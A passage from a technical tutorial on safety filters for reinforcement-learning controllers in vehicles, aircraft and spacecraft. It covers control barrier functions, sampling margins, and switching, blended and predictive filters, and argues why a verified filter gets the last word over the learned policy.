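The proof uses Nagumo's theorem, which implies that a state starting in the safe set stays there if $\dot h \ge 0$ at every point on the set's edge. To leave, the state would have to cross the edge, and it cannot cross where $h$ isn't decreasing. At the edge $h = 0$, so $\alpha(h) = 0$ and the barrier condition reduces to $\dot h \ge 0$. A controller that satisfies the barrier condition everywhere in the safe set therefore keeps the state inside it, whatever the policy proposes.

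The argument needs several assumptions:

- The vehicle starts in the safe set, moves exactly as the model predicts, and the filter knows its state.
- The quadratic program has a solution at every state in the safe set, within the actuator limits.
- The filter updates its command continuously.
- $h$ is continuously differentiable and its gradient is not zero anywhere on the edge.
- The executed command is a Lipschitz continuous function of the state, which means that its rate of change with the state has a bound. This ensures that the equations of motion have one well-defined solution.

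The gradient assumption is easy to overlook, and Ames and colleagues note that an earlier paper on the theorem did not state it explicitly. Without the assumption, $h$ could be replaced with $h^3$, which defines the same safe set. The derivative of $h^3$ is $3h^2\dot h$, which is zero on the edge of the set under any command, so Nagumo's condition would hold even for a vehicle accelerating out of the set.

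The braking vehicle's $h$ also needs a small repair, because in the two-line formula it jumps from $-2p$ to $-p$ as the speed falls to zero. The formula $h = -2p - \max(0, v)^2$ describes the same safe set without the jump and is continuously differentiable. When the vehicle is at rest at the obstacle ($p = 0$, $v = 0$), however, the condition becomes $0 \ge 0$, so the filter allows full acceleration, while at nearby moving states on the edge of the safe set it commands full braking. The executed command is therefore not continuous there, and the theorem doesn't apply. In the ideal model, a vehicle that starts at rest with some distance to spare slowly approaches this state but never reaches it. On a real vehicle, a small standoff distance keeps it away. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives general conditions under which the quadratic program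 produces a Lipschitz continuous command.

Ames and colleagues add two results that support using the condition. First, if the safe set is closed and bounded, $h$ has a non-zero gradient on its edge, and some controller can keep the vehicle inside, then some $\alpha$ exists for which the condition always has a solution. Second, if the condition can also be met outside the set, the filter brings a vehicle that a disturbance has pushed out back towards it. Outside, $h$ is negative, so $-\alpha(h)$ is positive and $h$ has to rise. The second result does not help the braking vehicle while it is moving forward, because full braking only holds $h$ constant, and once $h$ is negative the collision is unavoidable.

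### When the command does not appear in the condition

Without the stopping distance, the barrier function would be the limit itself, $h = -p$, and the filter would have nothing to adjust. The derivative $\dot h = -v$ does not contain the acceleration, so $L_g h = 0$ and the barrier condition becomes $-v + \alpha(-p) \ge 0$. The command has no effect on whether this condition holds at the current state. Hobbs and colleagues use the same example and note that even unlimited thrust would not help.

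The relative degree of $h$ is the number of times one must differentiate it before the command appears. A position limit alone has relative degree two when the command is the vehicle's acceleration, because $\ddot h = -u$. The stopping-distance function has relative degree one while the vehicle moves forward, because it already contains the speed.

A higher-order barrier function is a way to use the bare limit anyway. The designer takes the left-hand side of the condition that had no command in it and treats it as a new safety function:

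$$h_e = \dot h + k_1 h = -v - k_1 p.$$

Keeping $h_e$ non-negative means keeping the speed below $k_1$ times the distance. The derivative of $h_e$ does contain the command, and the barrier condition for it, $\dot h_e \ge -k_2 h_e$, becomes

$$u \le -k_1 v + k_2(-v - k_1 p).$$

With $k_1 = k_2 = 1$ and $v = 1$, the filter allows commands of at most 0 at two metres and −1 at one metre. The stopping-distance function allowed at most 0.5 and −0.5 at the same distances.

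In the version that Ames and colleagues call an exponential control barrier function, the constants must also suit the starting state. Both $h$ and $h_e$ must be non-negative at the start, so a vehicle that starts at $p = -2$ with $v = 1$ requires $k_1$ to be at least 0.5.

This construction ignores the actuator limits. With $k_1 = 1$, a speed of 3 metres per second at 3 metres from the obstacle satisfies $h_e \ge 0$, but the vehicle needs 4.5 metres to stop. The filter would command a deceleration of 3 metres per second squared, and the brakes can deliver only 1. On the line $h_e = 0$, the required deceleration is $k_1^2$ times the distance, so the brakes suffice only within $1/k_1^2$ metres of the obstacle. Lowering $k_1$ to 0.1 extends this range to 100 metres, but the filter would then limit the vehicle to 0.1 metres per second at a distance of one metre, where the highest safe speed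 is 1.41.

The stopping-distance function avoids this trade-off because its formula includes the maximum deceleration. It follows a general method from Ames and colleagues, which is to choose an evasive manoeuvre that the actuators can perform and define $h$ as the smallest margin during that manoeuvre. Under mild conditions, this $h$ is a control barrier function and the manoeuvre's command always satisfies the barrier condition, so the quadratic program always has a solution.

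On an aircraft, different commands can appear in different derivatives of position. In the model of Molnar and colleagues, the acceleration and pitch commands appear in the second derivative and the roll command appears only in the third, so their first geofence filter did not use roll.

### Weights and several limits

The plain distance $\|u - u_{RL}\|^2$ treats one unit of every command as equally important. That is reasonable for three torques in newton metres. An aircraft filter, however, may have to compare a forward acceleration in metres per second squared with a roll rate in radians per second, and 1 radian per second is a fast roll of 57 degrees per second. Molnar and colleagues therefore minimise a weighted distance,

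$$(u - u_{RL})^T\, \Gamma\, (u - u_{RL}),$$

where $\Gamma$ is a symmetric, positive definite matrix. In the simplest case it is diagonal, with one positive weight for each command. The closed form survives with a small change, because the correction now points along $\Gamma^{-1}a$:

$$u_{safe} = u_{RL} + \max\big(0,\, -(a \cdot u_{RL} + b)\big)\,\frac{\Gamma^{-1}a}{a^T\Gamma^{-1}a}.$$

If two commands must satisfy $u_1 + u_2 \ge 1$ and the policy proposes zero for both, equal weights give $(0.5, 0.5)$. With a weight of 4 on the second, the answer is $(0.8, 0.2)$. Both answers satisfy the constraint exactly. As long as the actuators can deliver the result, the weights affect only how the correction is divided between them, not whether the condition holds at that moment. If the roll entry of $L_g h$ is zero, the constraint doesn't depend on the roll command, and a filter with diagonal weights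 leaves that command unchanged however small its weight is.

When there are several limits, the designer can give the quadratic program one constraint for each, and the closest safe command may then lie at a corner where two constraints meet. Alternatively, the designer can use the smooth minimum of Molnar and colleagues to combine all the limits into a single function, so that the closed form still applies. The derivative of this function is a weighted sum of the individual derivatives, with the most weight on the limits closest to violation.

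Neither approach ensures that a solution exists. The two constraints can still conflict when the braking vehicle is between an obstacle and a pursuer. For the linear systems in their study, Mousavi and colleagues derive the region of states in which the constraints and actuator limits are compatible, and they use linear programs to certify that a given region lies within it. They also identify conflicts that no adjustment of the gains (constants like $k_1$ and $k_2$ above) can resolve.

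The number of constraints grows quickly when the safe set is implicit, because the condition must hold along the whole simulated backup manoeuvre. In practice, the filter enforces one constraint per simulated point. In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, the filter simulates a spacecraft's rotation for 3 seconds in steps of 0.05 seconds, giving 61 points. It must also compute how a small change in the present state would shift each point, which requires solving a further set of differential equations alongside the simulation. The backup controller has to be smooth for these derivatives to exist.

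### Commands held between samples

A real flight computer sends a command, holds it for a fixed interval $T$ and then measures again, so a command that satisfies the barrier condition at the start of the interval may violate it before the end.

Suppose the braking vehicle is 20 centimetres from the obstacle and moving at 0.1 metres per second. Then $h = 0.39$, and with $\alpha(h) = h$ the filter allows an acceleration of up to 0.95 metres per second squared. This is harmless if the filter runs continuously, because it reduces the limit as soon as the speed rises. But if the computer holds the command for half a second, the vehicle will be 3 centimetres from the obstacle, moving at 0.575 metres per second, and will need 16.5 centimetres to stop.

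One remedy is to add a margin to the condition. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, compare several such margins. In the notation used here, their least cautious condition in most of the comparisons is

$$\dot h \ge -\frac{\gamma}{T}h + \frac{T}{2}\eta, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

The constant $\eta$ is a bound on how fast $\dot h$ can fall during the interval, for any permitted command. The proof takes two lines. After a time $\tau$ within the interval, $h$ is at least $h + \dot h\tau - \frac{1}{2}\eta\tau^2$, with $h$ and $\dot h$ measured at the start. Inserting the condition gives

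$$h(\tau) \ge \Big(1 - \frac{\gamma\tau}{T}\Big)h + \frac{\eta}{2}\,\tau(T - \tau),$$

and neither term is negative between one sample and the next.

For the braking vehicle, $\ddot h = -2u(1 + u)$ under a constant command. Full acceleration is the worst case, so $\eta = 4$. With $\gamma = 1$, the filter stops $h$ from shrinking once it falls to $2T^2$. Since $h$ is twice the spare stopping distance, the vehicle loses 25 centimetres at $T = 0.5$, 1 centimetre at $T = 0.1$ and a tenth of a millimetre at $T = 0.01$. Sampling ten times as fast therefore makes the lost distance a hundred times smaller, compared with only about ten times smaller, once the steps are short, under the older type of margin that Breeden and colleagues set out to improve.

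In their spacecraft simulation, an instrument must stay at least 36 degrees away from the Sun, and the controller runs at 10 hertz. For a spacecraft at rest, the margin above widens the forbidden cone to about 37 degrees. The next best fixed margin (one that uses a single worst-case value for all states) widens it to about 90 degrees, and the other two leave no permitted direction. With each of those three margins, the simulated spacecraft eventually turned away from its target attitude. A margin that is too large can therefore make the mission fail even though the instrument is safe.

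Margins also need spare control power. The existence result of Breeden and colleagues assumes that the actuators can push $h$ away from zero with power to spare, but full braking only holds the braking vehicle's $h$ constant. If the designer computes $h$ from a weaker deceleration than the brakes deliver, the vehicle has spare braking power while it is moving.

The designer can also sample quickly, leave out the margin and accept a small violation. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that, under its assumptions, for any positive $d$ the designer chooses, a small enough sampling error keeps the state in the slightly enlarged set $h \ge -d$. The violation is acceptable if the designer has placed the limit slightly short of the real obstacle.

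Yang and Ben-Larbi (2026), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Reorientation with Pointing Keep-Out Constraint*, put a filter with sampling margins behind a learned policy. The policy turns a spacecraft to a new attitude while a telescope must stay out of a cone around a bright object such as the Sun. The filter, which Breeden and Panagou developed, returns the torque closest to the one the policy proposes. Let $s$ be the cosine of the cone's half-angle minus the cosine of the angle between telescope and Sun, so that $s$ is positive outside the cone. (The paper uses the opposite sign.) The torque appears only in the second derivative of $s$, as with a position limit, and the barrier function again contains a stopping distance:

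$$h = s + \frac{\dot s\,|\dot s|}{2\mu}.$$

While the telescope approaches the cone, $\dot s$ is negative and $h \ge 0$ means $\dot s^2/(2\mu) \le s$. This is the braking vehicle's condition with $\mu$ as the deceleration. The paper allows values of $\mu$ up to 0.0025 per second squared. At that value, a telescope 10 degrees outside a 30-degree cone may approach it at up to about 2 degrees per second. A rough calculation from the paper's inertia and torque limit suggests that stopping from that speed takes about a tenth of the available torque.

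Every 0.1 seconds the filter computes the lowest values that $s$ and $h$ could have at the next sample. For $s$, it starts from the present value and rate, adds the effect of the torque, and subtracts allowances for unknown disturbances and for changes in the dynamics while the torque is constant. The filter permits a torque only if the worst-case $s$ is at least a small margin $\delta$ and the worst-case $h$ is at least another margin $\Delta$. Both conditions are necessary because $h$ can be positive even inside the cone, if the telescope is turning out of it fast enough. With suitable margins, meeting both conditions at the sampling times also protects the telescope between samples, and the filter can still express the conditions in a quadratic program.

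*Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) replaces the derivative condition with one that compares the current value of $h$ with its predicted value at the next sample, plus a margin for the time in between. Relative degree no longer matters, because even if $h$ depends only on position, its value half a second later depends on the command. But $h$ must still leave the filter a valid command at every state, and $h = -p$ does not, because no command can stop a vehicle in time when it is 1 centimetre from the obstacle and moving towards it at 3 metres per second. The predicted value of $h$ also need not be linear in the command, so the problem may no longer be a quadratic program.

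### When the permitted commands are not convex

The same difficulty arises when the command enters the equations of motion non-linearly. In *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars*, Squires, Odom and Kira (2025) study a small aircraft whose policy commands thrust, load factor $n$ and bank angle $\beta$. Drag grows with the square of the load factor, and the nose rises or falls according to $n\cos\beta$.

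In this model, the aircraft's pitch must stay below 10 degrees, and the safety margin may shrink by at most half in each 0.1-second step. At a pitch of 8 degrees and a speed of 17.5 metres per second, a safe command must satisfy $n\cos\beta \le 1.30$, where $n$ is the load factor and $\beta$ is the bank angle. A load factor of 1.5 meets this limit with a bank of 30 degrees to either side, but exceeds it with the wings level, which is halfway between those two commands. The safe commands therefore form a non-convex region. A solver that improves its answer in small steps can settle on a command that banks one way when a closer safe command banks the other way, and in general no method finds the closest one fast enough for use in flight.

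Discrete time can cause the same problem even with linear dynamics, because $h$ at the next state may be a non-convex function of the command. A common workaround is to use the continuous-time condition with very short time steps. Squires and colleagues cite an earlier aircraft simulation that had to run at 200 hertz to avoid collisions. But short steps make reinforcement learning harder.

They start instead from one command that they can prove safe. The aircraft levels its wings, sets its thrust to hold its speed, and raises the nose if it is descending. From every state in the safe set, this command satisfies the conditions on speed, pitch and altitude together, provided the engine has enough thrust. The filter therefore always has an answer, and the remaining question is how much effort to spend on finding a closer one. They compare three overrides:

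- The simplest sends the known safe command whenever the proposal fails.
- The second searches the straight line from the proposal to the known safe command and takes the closest point that passes the check.
- The third trains an additional neural network to suggest a safe command close to the proposal. The network sometimes suggests an unsafe one, so the filter checks its output, searches the lines from the proposal to both the network's suggestion and the known safe command, and takes the closest command that passes.

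All three test the actual condition before sending a command and can fall back on the known safe command. The approximation can therefore leave the executed command further from the policy's command than necessary, but it can't make the executed command less safe. For a single command, as on the braking vehicle, the line search gives the same answer as the projection.

In simulation, none of the three methods broke a limit during training, while each of five reinforcement learning methods without such an override accumulated at least 10,000 unsafe episodes in the aircraft task. The proof already guarantees zero violations as long as the aircraft behaves as modeled, so comparing rewards is more informative. The network's overrides were closer to the proposed commands than the simplest override's, but all three methods earned nearly the same reward in the aircraft task. Squires and colleagues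 suggest that the policy, which trained with the override in place, learned to avoid triggering it. In a second task, a car changing lanes in traffic, the network earned more than the simplest override, but training with it took three times as long, compared with 1.7 times for the aircraft.

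## How do filters that switch, blend or look ahead differ from projection?

A projection filter considers every command the actuators can deliver and sends the permitted one closest to what the policy proposed. A switching filter chooses only between the policy's command and the backup controller's. A blended filter sends a mixture of those two, and a predictive filter plans a sequence of commands and sends the first.

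### The switching filter

At every control step, a switching filter works as follows:

1. Simulate one step under the proposed command.
2. Test whether the backup controller could keep the vehicle within its limits from the resulting state, either by evaluating $h$ or by simulating the backup manoeuvre.
3. If it could, send the proposed command.
4. Otherwise, send the backup controller's command for the present state.

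The safety proof is by induction. Suppose the backup controller can keep the vehicle safe from its current state. If the filter passes the proposal, the backup controller can also keep the vehicle safe from the next state, because step 2 checked this. If the filter sends the backup command, the vehicle moves one step along a manoeuvre that was already safe.

This example uses the braking vehicle with steps of 0.1 seconds, a policy that always proposes full acceleration and a backup controller that always commands −1. The last column shows the projection filter with $\alpha(h) = h$.

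| State | After one step at $u = 1$ | $h$ after the step | Switching sends | Projection sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $p = -1$, $v = 1$ | $p = -0.895$, $v = 1.1$ | 0.58 | 1 | −0.5 |
| $p = -0.65$, $v = 1$ | $p = -0.545$, $v = 1.1$ | −0.12 | −1 | −0.85 |

At one metre, the switching filter does nothing, while the projection filter is already braking at half strength. At 65 centimetres, the switching filter goes straight to full braking.

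Some filters simulate the policy instead of the backup controller and switch when the simulated flight breaks a limit. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows with a three-state counterexample that this popular rule is unsafe. The rule also fails for the braking vehicle. At 3 metres per second and 4 metres from the obstacle, one second of full acceleration covers 3.5 metres, so a one-second simulation finds no collision. But the vehicle needs 4.5 metres to stop, even if it brakes immediately. A longer simulation fails in the same way at higher speeds.

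Testing the backup controller fixes this but causes some unnecessary interventions. In a second counterexample from the same paper, the policy always returns safely from a state where the backup controller would fail, but a switching filter never lets the vehicle enter that state. Designers can reduce these interventions by providing more than one backup manoeuvre. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System for fighter aircraft chooses from nine, and a popular approach is to wait until only one manoeuvre still works and then fly it.

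Miller and colleagues use reinforcement learning to train the switching rule itself. The rule earns a point for every step in which the untrusted controller is in control, and a penalty for a collision. They prove that a penalty of $r_{max}/(\gamma^n(1-\gamma))$ is large enough to make the best possible rule avoid collisions, where $r_{max}$ is the largest reward per step, $\gamma$ the discount factor and $n$ the number of states. With finitely many states and no randomness, a fixed rule that ever collides does so within $n$ steps, early enough for the discounted penalty to outweigh all the reward the rule could earn. The result extends to models with random transitions if the designer divides the penalty by the probability of the least likely possible path of $n$ steps. In the experiments, $n$ is instead the maximum number of steps, 400, and the discount factor is 0.995, so the penalty is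 about 1,500 points. In simulations of vehicles and aircraft following a leader, the learned rule caused no collisions and often used the untrusted controller over 50% more than the standard rules did, though in two of the five scenarios a standard rule used it more. The theorem covers only the best possible rule, which training may not find, so the evidence that the trained network is safe comes from tests.

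Simulating a single manoeuvre also leaves out disturbances to the vehicle. *Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Attitude Control Under Nondeterministic Assumptions* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in under any disturbance within a stated bound. The filter first computes a box around the states that the proposed command could lead to, then a sequence of boxes for the backup manoeuvre from there. It passes the command if every box is within the limits and the last one lies inside the backup set. The boxes are larger than the true reachable sets, so the test is cautious, but it is fast because one simulation of a system with twice as many variables gives two opposite corners of each box. On a spacecraft test platform at Georgia Tech, the filter needed about 1 millisecond of each 100-millisecond control interval.

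### Returning control, and chatter

The filter also needs a rule for handing control back after the backup controller takes over. An unlatched filter hands it back as soon as the test in step 2 succeeds again. A latched filter waits for a separate release condition, such as a fixed time, a particular vehicle state or a human operator's approval. The F-16's ground-collision system is latched and holds its recovery manoeuvre until the aircraft is on a collision-free course.

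Unlatched filters tend to chatter, meaning the command jumps back and forth between the two controllers. If the braking vehicle starts at $p = -1$, $v = 1$ and the policy constantly outputs full acceleration, the filter passes the policy's command for two steps, brakes for a second, passes the command for one more step and then brakes until the vehicle stops a centimetre from the obstacle. It then alternates two steps of full acceleration with two of full braking, repeating the cycle every 0.4 seconds for as long as the policy outputs full acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues note that chattering wears actuators, interrupts onboard components and makes the ride unpleasant for passengers.

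Latching slows the cycle down. If the filter returns control only when the vehicle is no longer moving forward and is at least 25 centimetres from the obstacle, the vehicle rolls back and forth over about half a metre every 2.8 seconds. This puts much less strain on the actuators, but the policy loses control for longer each time, and the conflict remains because the policy still steers the vehicle towards positions that the filter blocks.

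### What "minimally invasive" means

Projection filters can intervene well before the last possible moment, though engineers often call them "minimally invasive", which is easy to misread as meaning that they wait until then. In the braking example, Hobbs and colleagues start the vehicle at rest, 1.75 metres from the obstacle, with a constant proposal of full acceleration. The switching filter lets it reach 1.3 metres per second before braking. A projection filter with $\alpha(h) = h$ starts reducing the command at 0.66 metres per second, and the vehicle never exceeds about 0.83.

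The projection filter is minimally invasive in the narrower sense that it sends the command closest to the proposal among those that satisfy the barrier condition. The choice of $\alpha$ determines how early it intervenes. With $\alpha(h) = 5h$, it too would pass full acceleration at $p = -1$, $v = 1$.

A discrete-time barrier condition separates the timing of an intervention from its size. Schoellig and colleagues give it as

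$$h(x_{k+1}) - h(x_k) \ge -\alpha(h(x_k)), \qquad \alpha(r) \le r,$$

where $x_k$ is the state at step $k$. The least strict choice, $\alpha(r) = r$, reduces this to $h(x_{k+1}) \ge 0$, which is exactly the switching filter's test. A projection filter that used it would intervene at the same moment as the switching filter, but far more gently. At $p = -0.65$, $v = 1$, the closest command that passes is an acceleration of 0.47, whereas the switching filter sends −1. The vehicle would be at the edge of the safe set one step later and would then have to brake fully, so the gentler command leaves no margin for error.

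The tutorial also uses "minimally invasive" in the other sense, for a filter that intervenes only when absolutely necessary. Pilots care about this sense. In a 1995 study for the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment it could still work.

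### The blended filter

A blended filter avoids the jump by changing the mixture gradually:

$$u_{safe} = (1 - \lambda)\,u_{RL} + \lambda\,u_{backup}, \qquad \lambda = e^{-\beta \max(0,\,h)}.$$

Deep inside the safe set, $h$ is large, $\lambda$ is close to 0 and the policy has almost full control. At the edge, $\lambda = 1$ and the backup controller has all of it. The constant $\beta$ determines how close to the edge the change takes place. Singletary and colleagues used this formula on the F-16, with $h$ computed by simulating the backup turn. For the braking vehicle at 1 metre per second, with a proposal of 1 and a backup command of −1, the filters compare as follows:

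| Position $p$ | $h$ | Blended, $\beta = 1$ | Blended, $\beta = 5$ | Projection, $\alpha(h) = h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 3 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.99 | −0.5 |
| −0.65 | 0.3 | −0.48 | 0.55 | −0.85 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The safety argument depends only on the last row. Since $h$ changes continuously, the vehicle must reach a state where $h = 0$ before it can leave the safe set. There the filter passes on the backup command alone. The safe set is forward invariant under the backup controller, so this command keeps the vehicle inside.

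Like the basic proof for projection, this one assumes that the filter updates continuously. If the computer holds each command for 0.1 seconds, the blended filter with $\beta = 5$ sends 0.55 at $p = -0.65$. The largest command that would keep the vehicle in the safe set for that step is 0.47, so the vehicle leaves the set before the step ends. Unlike a switching filter, a blended filter does not test the next state before it sends a command, so it needs either a fast update rate or a smaller $\beta$.

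The main advantage is that the filter needs only the value of $h$. Projection also needs the gradient, which for an implicit safe set with $n$ state variables adds $n^2$ differential equations to the simulation. That is 64 for the eight-variable F-16 model and 169 for a quadcopter model with 13 variables. Without gradients, the designer can also combine limits by taking their minimum, even though the result can have kinks, and the relative degree of a limit no longer matters. Actuator ranges need no separate handling, because a mixture of two commands within the range is also within it.

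Singletary, Swann and colleagues (2022), in *Onboard Safety Guarantees for Racing Drones*, developed the blended filter for a drone whose 10-gram microcontroller could not run the gradient-based version in real time. On that microcontroller, the blended filter took about 350 microseconds per update and ran 400 times a second. In a simulation of an inverted pendulum, it was about ten times faster to evaluate than the implicit barrier filter. With gains high enough for a rapid approach to the edge, the barrier filter oscillated there but the blended filter did not. The paper attributes the oscillation to numerical instability in the optimisation.

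Blending changes safe commands as well as unsafe ones. If the policy proposes −0.8 at $p = -1$, $v = 1$, the projection filter passes it unchanged, while the blended filter with $\beta = 1$ sends −0.87. Blending also applies the same $\lambda$ to every command, so near a geofence it restricts motion along the fence as well as towards it. A projection filter restricts only motion towards the fence, which the racing-drone paper acknowledges is a distinct advantage.

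The backup controller also has to move the vehicle away from the edge. Suppose the braking vehicle's backup controller brakes and then holds still. If the vehicle stops exactly at the obstacle, $\lambda$ is 1 and the executed command is 0, even if the policy proposes to reverse. The drone's backup controller therefore flies back to a set distance from the fence before it stops. The paper's filter also divides $h$ by the speed towards the fence, so it intervenes early in a fast approach without being overcautious in a slow one.

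### The implicit barrier filter

An implicit barrier filter is a projection filter that applies the barrier condition to the margins along the simulated backup manoeuvre. It has the advantages of projection but requires computing the gradients. For the braking vehicle with full braking as the backup, the smallest margin on the simulated path is the distance left when the vehicle stops, which is $h/2$. Applying the barrier condition to that margin gives the same bound as before, −0.5 at one metre, without requiring a formula for the safe set.

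The filter simulates the backup manoeuvre at every step but may never fly it. *Safety from Fast, In-the-Loop Reachability with Application to UAVs* (Llanes, Abate and Coogan, 2022) describes the backup controller as a certificate that safety remains within reach. In its case study, two quadcopters receive commands that would make them collide. Even keeping a quadcopter away from a vertical wall is difficult with an ordinary barrier function. When the quadcopter hovers level, its thrust has no horizontal part, so no command appears in the second derivative of the distance to the wall, but thrust does appear as soon as the quadcopter tilts. The relative degree therefore changes with the state, whereas a higher-order barrier function needs it to be fixed. An implicit barrier function has relative degree one under mild conditions.

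Like the spacecraft attitude filter, their filter uses boxes of reachable states to allow for disturbances. It finds the moment in the backup manoeuvre when the box lies deepest inside the backup set and applies the barrier condition to the margin at that moment. Because this moment shifts only slightly between updates, the filter searches mainly around the previous one. A small onboard computer calculates the reachable set for the two vehicles' eight variables in under 5 milliseconds and solves the optimisation in under 1, which allows 100 updates a second. If the optimisation has no solution, the filter sends the backup command.

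### The predictive safety filter

All the filters so far that rely on a backup manoeuvre fix it in advance. A predictive safety filter searches for one. It plans $N$ commands, of which the first should be as close as possible to the policy's proposal:

$$\min_{u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}} \|u_0 - u_{RL}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \varphi(x_i) \ge 0 \text{ for } i < N, \quad h_b(x_N) \ge 0,$$

where $x_0$ is the present state, the model predicts each $x_{i+1}$ from $x_i$ and $u_i$, and every command must be within the actuators' range. The last condition requires the plan to end in a backup set, where a simple controller can take over. The filter sends $u_0$, discards the rest and plans again at the next step. Schoellig and colleagues describe model predictive shielding, a method from reinforcement learning, as the version that simulates one fixed backup policy instead of searching.

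The planning horizon matters a great deal if the backup set is small. Suppose each of the braking vehicle's plans has 10 steps of 0.1 seconds and must end at rest. Ten steps of full braking remove 1 metre per second, so a vehicle at that speed has to brake fully even when the obstacle is 100 metres away. With 30 steps, it could travel at almost 3 metres per second before it had to brake fully. If the plan could end anywhere in the full safe set, a single step would be enough, and the filter would send the 0.47 from the discrete barrier condition.

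The search may also fail at some step. In *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) handle this by having the filter fall back on the last valid plan. If a plan of $N$ commands was valid one step ago and the model is correct, its remaining $N - 1$ commands are still valid. The filter therefore searches again with a horizon of $N - 1$, which guarantees at least that one solution. If the longer search keeps failing, the horizon shrinks step by step until the vehicle is in the backup set and the simple controller takes over. The switching filter can also fall back on a stored plan. Hobbs and colleagues point out that its backup controller can then be a black box that sometimes produces bad manoeuvres, provided the filter checks each manoeuvre and stores the last one that passed.

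If the model is slightly wrong, the old plan may no longer work. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits along the plan, so that later states must keep a larger margin. In their example, a learned policy swings up a pendulum that must not overshoot, and the limits have shrunk by 38% by the last step of each 20-step plan. The guarantee is probabilistic because it depends on a bound on the model error that holds with a chosen probability.

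### A chaser spacecraft

In an example from Hobbs and colleagues, looking ahead is much easier than finding a formula. A 50-kilogram chaser spacecraft moves around a target in the plane of the target's orbit. Its thrusters deliver at most 0.5 newtons along each axis, which gives an acceleration of at most 0.01 metres per second squared. The chaser must stay out of a square that extends 0.5 kilometres from the target in each direction. It must also keep its speed along each axis below 0.5 metres per second plus $2n$ times its distance from the target, where $n = 0.001027$ radians per second is the target's orbital rate and the distance is the larger of the two coordinates.

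At the edge of the square, the speed limit is 1.53 metres per second. From that speed, the thrusters alone would need about two and a half minutes and 117 metres to stop the chaser, so many states that break no limit are already unsafe. The braking vehicle's formula would not reliably identify these states, because orbital motion adds accelerations up to nearly half of what the thrusters deliver.

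The filter instead plans a manoeuvre that can end on a thrust-free elliptical orbit around the target, as in the docking study, so the chaser doesn't have to come to rest. These ellipses are twice as long as they are wide, and they stay outside the square if their half-width is at least 560 metres. They also satisfy the speed limit, because the speed along either axis never exceeds $2n$ times the distance. The square makes the search harder, because every planned point must lie beyond one of its four sides and the solver has to choose which. This choice makes the problem a mixed-integer quadratic program, in which some variables must be whole numbers.

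Once a second, the filter predicts where the proposed thrust would take the chaser and searches for a plan from there. If one exists, it lets the thrust through. If not, it sends the first command of a plan from the present state. It is therefore a switching filter whose backup controller is a planner. An implicit barrier filter would not suit this planner because, unlike a switching filter, it needs a backup controller that varies smoothly with the state, and a plan can change abruptly from one side of the square to another.

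### The filters compared

| Filter | What the designer supplies | Work at each step | Smoothness | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection with explicit safe set | $h$, its gradient and $\alpha$; no backup controller | A formula or a small quadratic program | Usually continuous | Intervenes early if $\alpha$ is cautious; loses any safe states that $h$ leaves out |
| Switching | Backup controller, and $h$ or a backup set | One predicted step, then $h$ or a simulation | Jumps, and may chatter | Intervenes late but with the full backup command; excludes states the backup cannot handle |
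| Blended | Backup controller that moves away from the edge, $\beta$, and $h$ or a backup set | $h$ or one simulation; no gradients or solver | Continuous | Alters safe commands too; restricts motion along the edge |
| Implicit barrier | Smooth backup controller, backup set and $\alpha$ | A simulation with its sensitivities, then a quadratic program | Usually continuous | Depends on $\alpha$ and on what the backup can handle |
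| Predictive | Model, horizon, backup set and a controller for it | An optimisation over the whole plan, non-convex for most non-linear vehicles | Can jump when the plan changes | Not tied to one manoeuvre; limited by the horizon and the tightened limits |

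## Why does the filter, and not the policy, have the last word?

Aerospace designers put the filter last, so the policy's output reaches the actuators only through it. A filter could instead flag an unsafe command and leave the final command to the policy. Designers put it last because of what an engineer can prove about each arrangement.

### The argument for final authority

Let $K(x)$ be the set of commands that the filter accepts in state $x$. For the braking vehicle one metre from the obstacle at 1 metre per second, a projection filter with $\alpha(h) = h$ accepts commands from −1 to −0.5. A correctly built filter satisfies

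$$F(x, u_{RL}) \in K(x) \quad \text{for every } x \in C_S \text{ and every } u_{RL}.$$

The safety proof requires this property, along with a correct model of the vehicle and a start in the safe set. It does not depend on the network's parameters $\theta$, so it still holds if an engineer retrains the policy, doubles its size or replaces it. Hobbs and colleagues list this among the main attractions of the approach, because safety verification gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex and does not have to be repeated after the controller is updated. The proof does depend on the vehicle, however. A heavier payload, for example, alters the braking distance, so the old proof no longer applies.

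The filter gets the last word because engineers can prove how it will behave, even though it often flies worse than the policy. In the counterexample from Miller and colleagues, the policy could always return safely from a state that the switching filter put off limits. If the policy could overrule the filter whenever it estimated the risk to be low, engineers would have to prove that this estimate is never badly wrong, which is the same unsolved problem of verifying the network.

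"Every $u_{RL}$" has to include outputs that are not sensible commands. A numerical fault can make a network return "not a number", a special value for which every ordinary comparison is false. A filter with the rule "if the proposal exceeds −0.5, send −0.5, otherwise send the proposal" would pass that value to the actuators. The rule "if the proposal lies between −1 and −0.5, send it, otherwise send −0.5" treats ordinary proposals above −0.5 the same way but also replaces "not a number" with −0.5. The filter also needs a rule for what to do if the network crashes and sends nothing.

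### Paths round the filter

The proof covers only commands that pass through the filter. A policy may have other ways to affect the vehicle, and some of them are easy to miss.

The filter that Singletary and colleagues flew on the modified F-16 computes a load factor and a roll rate. It does not control airspeed, although the radius of its backup turn depends heavily on speed:

$$R = \frac{V^2}{g \tan\phi},$$

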